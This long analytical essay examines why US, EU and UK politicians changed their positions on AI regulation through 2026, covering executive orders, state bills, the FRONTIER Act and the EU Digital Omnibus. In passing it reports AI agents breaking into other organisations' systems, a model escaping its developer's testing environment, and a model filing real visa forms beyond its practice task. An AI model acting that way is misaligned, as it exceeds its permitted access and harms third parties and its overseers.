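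Changes at CAISI suggest that Anthropic's model impressed officials more than the people who built it did. At the end of April, the administration dismissed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, days after he started. It replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. Unnamed officials said that nobody had told them about Burns's appointment. Hiring had also been neglected for some time. Khan blamed the June improvisation on earlier dismissiveness about the risks, which had left the government without experts or preparation. Axios cites an estimate that CAISI needs $84 million a year for its work under Trump's AI Action Plan and has $15 million.

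The administration was also divided. Bessent led much of the response to Mythos and reportedly wanted Trump to sign the order. Commerce wanted to keep control of testing, while the intelligence agencies were competing for it. The final order looks more like a compromise between these groups than a planned system. It puts the Treasury in charge of a cybersecurity clearinghouse and lets the NSA decide which models are covered, although CAISI has the most experience testing models.

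The NSA may have had its own reason to want early access, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. A model that finds unknown flaws is therefore a useful tool for it as well as a threat. The order lists cultivating America's "advanced AI-enabled capabilities" among its purposes, which is compatible with this motive. Some of what looks like new concern about safety could be a wish to use the models first. The available evidence can't separate the two, since either would lead the government to ask for early access.

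Hostility to Anthropic probably affected how the administration treated particular companies. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February, after the company refused to let it use Claude without restrictions, and the government labeled the company a national security threat. Kahn observes that officials examined plans to widen access to Mythos much more closely than OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, although the two models were similar in ability. But hostility to Anthropic can't explain the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, and Trump had told CNBC in the spring that Anthropic was "shaping up".

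Public opinion doesn't explain the timing well, because pollsters had found that Americans were uneasy about AI long before the change began in April. In the week of the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and more than 60 other allies of the president signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. A few days later, Trump called off even the voluntary version. The next day, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. Public opinion did make the change easier politically, because Trump risked annoying donors more than voters.

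Business lobbying delayed the signing of the order by 12 days and cut the review window by two-thirds. It didn't prevent the order or the much harsher restrictions that followed ten days later. A group of very rich supporters with direct access to the president could not keep a model on the market once officials had decided it was dangerous.

### Back to voluntary promises

By mid-September Trump had returned to the language of 2025. After Dario Amodei's first essay on slowing AI down, Trump rejected calls for guardrails and said the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On September 29 he signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The same day he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia,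 OpenAI and xAI announced an accord on AI safety. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Under the accord, the companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their models. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government can't enforce it. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The promise of outside audits still goes beyond the June order, which dealt with access to models and didn't address how companies manage them.

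Evidence of what the models could do doesn't explain this step well. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and Meta and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their own models. These incidents were arguably more alarming than Mythos, which had shown only what a hacker might do with a model. Yet the government controlled the release of Mythos and accepted promises after the incidents. One possible reason is that officials in the spring were thinking about foreign hackers, a familiar enemy, while the summer's incidents pointed to failures inside American companies that Trump regards as essential to competition with China and to the stock market.

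On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend what the government should do. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult AI companies, consumer groups and religious organizations. Including religious organizations may be a concession to religious conservatives in Trump's base, many of whom distrust AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Sacks among the task force's outside participants and says that its reported charter covers the dangers of excessive regulation as well as those of AI.

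The Force had its first case within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model practicing on a copy of a US government form had found the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. Between May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. The Force nevertheless told developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

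The Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and the next day three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) covers an October 17 interview in which Clayton said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and cited the visa forms as a reason to consider compulsory reports. If the Force recommends them, Trump's own officials will be asking for the same general kind of duty that he revoked on his first day. The content would differ, because Clayton is mainly asking about incidents that have already happened, whereas Biden wanted information about models before anything went wrong.

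A month after Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, the administration added dates to the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31. They also committed to minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027, and said they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance. The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company breaks a promise, though missing a deadline is not illegal.

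The election made binding rules more likely, but they would still not be easy to pass. The Force should report around the beginning of February 2027, a month after Democrats take control of Congress. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Based on the seat totals that Lau and colleagues gave at the start of December, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override Trump.

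## Did party alignment change what US politicians supported?

For most of 2025, the Trump administration wanted states to stop regulating AI, while many Republicans outside Washington wanted states to continue. This disagreement is a fairly good test of whether party alignment changed politicians' positions. If politicians follow party leaders, Republicans should have moved toward Trump's view soon after he stated it, and Democrats away from it. If politicians follow their voters, most in both parties should have favored regulation. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, which Hendrix (2026) cites, found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

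Republicans provide better evidence than Democrats of whether party alignment changed politicians' positions. By 2026 Democratic leaders and voters wanted much the same thing, so a Democrat who supported AI rules could have been following either. State politicians of both parties also had their own reason to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, since it would have taken away some of their power.

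### The ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican then closely identified with Trump, voted for it. She later posted on X that the clause violated states' rights and that she "would have voted NO" if she had known about it, as Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. She also warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

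Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described the right that June as starting to get nervous about AI. Greene was nervous, but it isn't clear that she had changed her mind. She had no earlier position on the federal ban on state AI rules, and her states' rights objection would apply equally to a federal ban on state farming rules. Her explanation that she hadn't read the provision before voting for it is probably true, because politicians are usually reluctant to admit this.

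Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, reversed herself within about a day. She had criticized the ban, then agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, on a compromise that would have shortened it to five years and added some limited exemptions. According to Woolf, the deal fell apart after Steve Bannon and others complained angrily to her office. Blackburn said the compromise could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed protections of its own. Creators matter in Tennessee, which has a large music industry and a 2024 law protecting singers from AI imitations of their voices.

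Blackburn's reasons were sincere enough, but they had been just as good the day before she changed her position. Pressure from Bannon's side of the party best explains the timing. Party alignment may therefore have moved her, unexpectedly, against the Trump administration, since the people she listened to were Trump allies who disagreed with it. When party leaders disagree, the idea that politicians follow their leaders doesn't clearly predict what they will support.

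On July 1 Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed removing the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. The Republican revolt was smaller than that margin suggests. Woolf names three other Republican rebels: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Those three and all 47 senators on the Democratic side would have made 50 votes, and an amendment fails on a tie, so Blackburn's vote was decisive if there were no other rebels. Once everyone knew the ban would lose, its supporters gave up nothing by voting against it, and even Cruz did so. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

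State Republicans had opposed the ban more openly. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported the budget and Trump's vision for AI but could not accept the ban. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the ban would undo a law her colleagues had just passed to protect children. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so it could not have responded until 2027.

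### After Trump made the demand himself

In the summer of 2025 Trump's advisers did most of the arguing for the ban on state AI laws, so senators could vote against it without openly defying him. That changed in November, when he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congressional leaders considered adding a block on state laws to the yearly defense bill. Although Republicans controlled both chambers, the leaders dropped the plan in December, according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, and Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws instead.

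Blackburn moved partway back toward Trump in December 2025, when she announced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a proposal for a single federal AI rulebook. The name she chose is a clear sign of party loyalty, but the content is compatible with what she said in July because it included protections for children and creators. She wanted Congress to act before it blocked the states from doing so.

Hawley's position, by comparison, hardly changed. In September 2023, under President Biden, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that an independent body license companies that develop powerful AI models. In 2025, according to an advocate Woolf interviewed, he was among the first lawmakers who wanted to "burn" the proposed ban "to the ground". That September he and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department testing program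 before deploying them. Hawley sought strict rules under both a Democratic and a Republican president, so party alignment explains very little of his position. He had been suspicious of large technology companies since at least 2017, when he investigated Google as Missouri's attorney general.

### Utah

The White House had more success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google, introduced HB 286, a bill similar to California's SB 53. Developers above SB 53's size thresholds would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children were likely to use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Whistleblowers could have sued.

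A Utah House committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate, while *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) says that its sponsor, Fiefia, withdrew it. Both could be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that the leadership won't bring to a vote.

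Utah is the case with the best evidence for party alignment, because support disappeared soon after the party's leaders objected. But Utah's senators also had a financial reason to give way, because Trump's December order put the state's broadband money at risk. We can't tell from their behavior whether they acted out of party loyalty or to protect the money.

On June 23 Fiefia beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result suggests that a Republican in a very Republican state could quarrel with Trump's White House over AI without ending his political career. It does not show that voters chose Fiefia because of his AI bill, as he was also known for a law that lets people move their data from one social network to another.

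Other state Republicans acted as if they had reached the same conclusion. A week before the primary, Fiefia and 202 other state legislators asked Congress not to freeze state AI laws. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that Illinois's SB 315 passed almost unanimously. The split was mainly between state and federal politicians, and party had little to do with it.

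Fiefia told Keith's panel in December that he would bring his bill back. He also said that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that division, Congress would handle much of what HB 286 covers. He presumably thinks states should act until Congress does.

### Newsom and Polis

Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later (Section 1 compares the two bills). In his veto message he complained that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting.

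SB 53 addresses neither complaint. It covers models above the same computing threshold, regardless of where customers use them. So Newsom's stated objections can't have been his main reasons for the veto, or he would have vetoed SB 53 too. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers, and when Newsom signed it he praised it for protecting the public while letting the industry grow.

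Party alignment may also help explain why Newsom signed SB 53, but he seems to have applied roughly the same standard to AI bills throughout, and lawmakers learned to write bills that met it. In 2024 a Democrat was president, and Newsom was under no pressure to take a stand on AI. By September 2025 he was one of Trump's best-known opponents and a likely presidential candidate, and a California law was a convenient way to defy Washington. But two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed bills that would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots and employers' use of automated decisions, both of which he considered too broad. He could have signed them if he had wanted to oppose Trump on AI.

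The two bills Newsom signed in September 2026 fit that standard too. SB 813 lets California recognize private organizations that check the safety of AI systems, and developers choose whether to use them. AB 1405, as introduced, required AI auditors to register with the state and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill stops a company from releasing a model, and neither requires an audit, whereas SB 1047 would have made developers hire an auditor every year.

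Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, moved in the direction Trump wanted, but he had been doing so since 2024. In May of that year he reluctantly signed the Colorado AI Act, the anti-discrimination law described in section 4. In his signing statement, he worried about the act's effect on the state's technology industry, asked legislators to revise it before it took effect, and hoped for a federal approach. Legislators postponed the act in 2025. On May 14, 2026, with lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department pending, Polis signed a replacement based mostly on telling people when AI is used on them.

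The lawsuits may have helped persuade legislators, but they can't explain Polis's position, which he took nearly two years earlier. If Democrats simply opposed whatever Trump wanted, Polis would have defended the law once the Justice Department attacked it.

### Marc Andreessen and Leading the Future

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen switched parties without changing his view of AI. He supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that governments should not hold the technology back. He compared those asking for regulation to the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", who support the same rules, some for profit and others on moral grounds. In July 2024 he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

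Only some of Andreessen's reasons concerned AI. He thought Biden's AI policy would favor a few big companies over startups. In interviews after the election, he said officials had told him in spring 2024 that the government intended to control AI closely and that he should not bother funding AI startups. This is his own account of a private meeting, so it is weak evidence of what the officials said. He also objected to Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency and to a proposed tax on unrealized investment gains.

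Each of these policies would have cost a venture capital firm money, so commercial interest explains the switch well. He may also sincerely believe that startups are good for the country, as most people who fund them do. Either way, his opinion of regulation came before his support for Trump and was one of the reasons for it.

His next step was Leading the Future, a super PAC meant to influence both parties. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates directly. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how the group copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, when it started in August 2025. Leading the Future has one branch for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025,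 together matching what Greg Brockman and his wife gave. A donor motivated by party loyalty would have no reason to pay for the Democratic branch. Still, the two investors gave $116 million in total for the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act before and after the election

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took the lead in writing the House's attempt at a federal law. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trahan wrote that Anthropic's Mythos had moved her to support it. Under their June 2026 draft, developers would accept federal rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, and in exchange states would stop making laws about AI development for three years.

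| | What states could not do | What Congress would put in its place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Regulate AI, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification | Sponsors replaced it within seven weeks |
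| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Those duties in federal form, plus emergency powers | Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Have weaker rules than the federal ones | The same, with wider incident reports and audits of AI that improves itself | Obernolte had not agreed by December 1 |

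Few people liked the June draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", that is, a minimum that states can exceed with a maximum that they cannot. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Massachusetts groups wrote to Trahan to complain, and Roll Call (2026) reported on advertisements aimed at her there. She answered that states would keep control over how people use AI, including uses that discriminate or harm consumers.

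The July bill narrowed the bar on state laws to three subjects and protected laws about children, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bar targets. In exchange, Congress would create three tiers of duties. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would be in the highest tier and would have to let a licensed private verifier assess them continually.

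The bill would also let the Commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless officials made a new finding, and the company could challenge it in court. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. This would have been a considerable improvement on the unexplained restrictions of June. Republican sponsors proposed these limits while a Republican president held the power to restrict models.

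In the statement that Representative Jay Obernolte's office published as *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of those sponsors, pointed to the AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Together with Trahan's remark about Mythos, this is the clearest case of members of Congress from both parties citing the same kind of capability evidence. That evidence moved them to support federal rules but didn't settle whether those rules should override state ones.

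Democrats won the House on November 3. Sixteen days later Trahan changed the bill's preemption clause so that states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. Her critics had asked for something like this in June and had no new argument in November, but she no longer needed Republican leaders to bring the bill to a vote. A ban on stricter state laws had been one of their conditions for supporting it. In June Axios had predicted that Democrats would make fewer concessions on preemption if they won the House. Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without Obernolte.

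Trahan had said in July that the bill gave developers "a single, clear national standard", so the revision gives up something she had publicly praised. She more likely had always cared less about a single standard than about passing a law, and offered it while it had bargaining value, than changed her mind about its merits in two weeks. Party alignment probably also contributed to the revision, because leading Democrats were siding with the states. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that JB Pritzker, who signed SB 315, told the incoming Congress to build on state laws and not override them.

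### Who paid a political price

Money alone doesn't explain why Alex Bores, the New York Democrat who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million on attacks that may well have hurt him, but Public First, the network of groups funded partly by Anthropic, spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

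Legislators who wrote other state AI laws did better. Scott Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi, a critic of his bill SB 1047, was leaving. Manny Rutinel, who helped write the Colorado act that Polis replaced, also won a House seat. Public First supported both.

Greene fared worst among the Republicans. Trump withdrew his support for her in November 2025, and she resigned from Congress in January 2026. They had quarreled over several things, mainly the release of government files on Jeffrey Epstein, so AI was at most a small part of the dispute. Blackburn announced a run for governor of Tennessee about a month after she helped defeat the ban, which suggests she did not expect Republican voters to hold it against her.

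Leading the Future could claim that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, while 10 of the 17 backed by Public First won. The comparison overstates Leading the Future's influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. HR NEWS, summarizing Sledge's (2026) count of spending records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says that the two biggest AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the industries' side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but most of the industries' money came from cryptocurrency, so the result is weak evidence about AI.

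Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, says he wants federal guardrails on AI. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would give no more.

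Voters' anger about AI may matter more than any donor, although much of it concerns data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping Democrats in key races, and NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them. A new member of Congress who won by attacking data centers has made promises about electricity bills and local building, but may have no view on audits of frontier models.

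The industry also needs fewer votes to stop a law than its opponents need to pass one. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Hawley, who has been asking since 2023 for stricter rules than those in the FRONTIER Act, is the most likely to do so.

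## Why did the EU and the UK delay rules they had promised?

The EU and the UK also backed away from AI rules they had promised. Economic worries seem to have mattered most in both places, along with Britain's wish to stay on good terms with Washington. Loyalty to an American party can't explain these delays. When AI agents began breaking into other organizations' systems in 2026, the EU already had a law on frontier models to enforce, while the UK's ruling party still hadn't introduced the one it had promised in 2024.

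### France, Germany, Italy and Mistral

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, so software that screens job applicants would carry heavy duties and a spam filter almost none. General-purpose models fit this scheme poorly because they have no single use. In December 2022 the national governments, which must agree on EU laws with the European Parliament, accepted some duties on general-purpose systems. Parliament asked for stricter ones in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

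In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy abandoned their earlier position. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, the term then used for large general-purpose models. Developers would publish a description of each model and its limits, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology itself.

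About two weeks earlier, at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, all three had signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They probably still believed this. But European companies had more at stake than when the governments reached their agreement in 2022. Mistral had started up in France in 2023 (section 5 covers its release policy), and Aleph Alpha, an older German developer, had just announced a large funding round.

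Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. He warned that the AI Act could kill the company, and in June 2023 he helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 European executives opposed Parliament's version of the law. That September the French government put him and Mistral's chief executive on its advisory committee on generative AI. According to French press reports, he had paid €176 for shares that were worth about €23 million by the end of the year.

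O therefore had an obvious commercial interest, but he may not have changed his mind. As minister, he had led talks on behalf of EU governments on the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms, nearly all of them American. Someone who wanted European companies to catch up with American ones could support that law and still oppose strict duties on Mistral. President Emmanuel Macron seems to have thought similarly. Days after negotiators settled the AI Act, he complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

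The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act kept codes of practice, which companies can use to show that they are meeting these duties. Developers of open-weight models below the threshold are exempt from most of the paperwork, and Mistral's models were below it at the time.

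In February 2024, three and a half weeks after the national governments approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were angry, because they had heard for months that lenient rules would protect an independent European alternative to companies like Microsoft.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new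 timetable.

| Rules | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged, with further bans added |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and marking synthetic content | August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on sale have until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
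| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay will also exempt more systems permanently. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Systems that public authorities use have separate rules.

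The Omnibus justifies the postponement by saying, correctly, that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. But the standards were already late in July 2025, when the Commission ruled out a pause, so their lateness doesn't explain why it had changed its mind by November. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had come to guide the Commission's economic policy, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. Concern about competitiveness was probably the main cause of the delay, and the missing standards made it easier to defend.

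American pressure is a weaker explanation. JD Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris that February, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. But the duties on general-purpose models affect American companies most, and the Omnibus did not change them. It mostly helped the banks, manufacturers and software companies, many of them European, that would have had to comply with the high-risk rules.

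Evidence about AI capabilities didn't slow the Omnibus. Six days before the Commission proposed it, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. Mythos appeared while legislators were still working on the text, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in at its systems eleven days before the law took effect. Most of this evidence had little to do with the postponed rules. A model's ability to hack is not a reason to hurry rules on hiring software, for example, though it is relevant to the rules on AI used in critical infrastructure, which were also postponed.

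### Enforcement in Brussels

The EU's response to the 2026 incidents shows more clearly in how it enforced the rules it had kept. On August 2, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

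The Commission moved slowly, however. It began by asking the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. In mid-October, Euronews described the incidents as the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On November 6, nearly four months after the attack, the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specifically how many incidents had happened, which models caused them and which took place in Europe.

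Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents can't work well without a duty to monitor the agents. She said the first step is always a request for information and a formal investigation could follow.

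*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that critics within the EU had already complained about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. It also reports that the EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking a global agreement despite Washington's opposition. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had also called for pacing frontier models, as Euronews reported in *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), four days after Dario Amodei's essay on the subject.

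Rapid progress in AI can also lead a government to promote the technology faster. On November 30, von der Leyen received a plan for spreading AI through European industry. The Commission had brought the plan forward from March 2027 because AI was moving so quickly. According to ioplus' *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), the Commission considers simpler regulation one of the essential conditions for the plan.

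### Labour's promised bill

The UK's retreat is clearer, because it never passed the rules it had promised. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit in November 2023, created the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, which companies let it access voluntarily. He said he would not rush to regulate. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, Labour repeated the aim in the King's Speech that month but did not name a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate in 2025.

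On February 11, 2025, the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Three days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not deal with bias or free speech. Later that month the Guardian reported that ministers had held back the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and that they feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Publicly, the government said it was still refining its proposals.

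Evidence of AI capabilities can't have caused this delay, because it was getting stronger. OpenAI released o1-preview two months after the election, and DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before the Paris summit. Relations with Washington fit the timing much better. So does the search for investment, since the government signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute.

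The new name probably changed the government's public message more than its view of the risk. The institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities and studying whether people could lose control of AI. By late 2026 its budget was about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). So the British government probably had better evidence about frontier models than any other government outside the US, but it still didn't legislate.

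### Britain after the 2026 incidents

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister in the summer of 2026. A government update on AI in early September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and an oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

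Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an event at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was exaggerating. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. These limits also don't stop companies from training models in California and selling them in Britain, or American agents from breaking into British systems.

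In a speech on October 12, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) was more open to new laws and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that his pledges came with no new regulatory power and no timetable.

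Narayan also said that the AI Security Institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing such models. Ministers may have dropped the bill partly to stay on good terms with Washington, but doing so didn't secure reliable access to the models.

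On November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which found ten gaps in the UK's rules, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a deployment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause dangerous training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to Labour, so party loyalty doesn't explain the demand.

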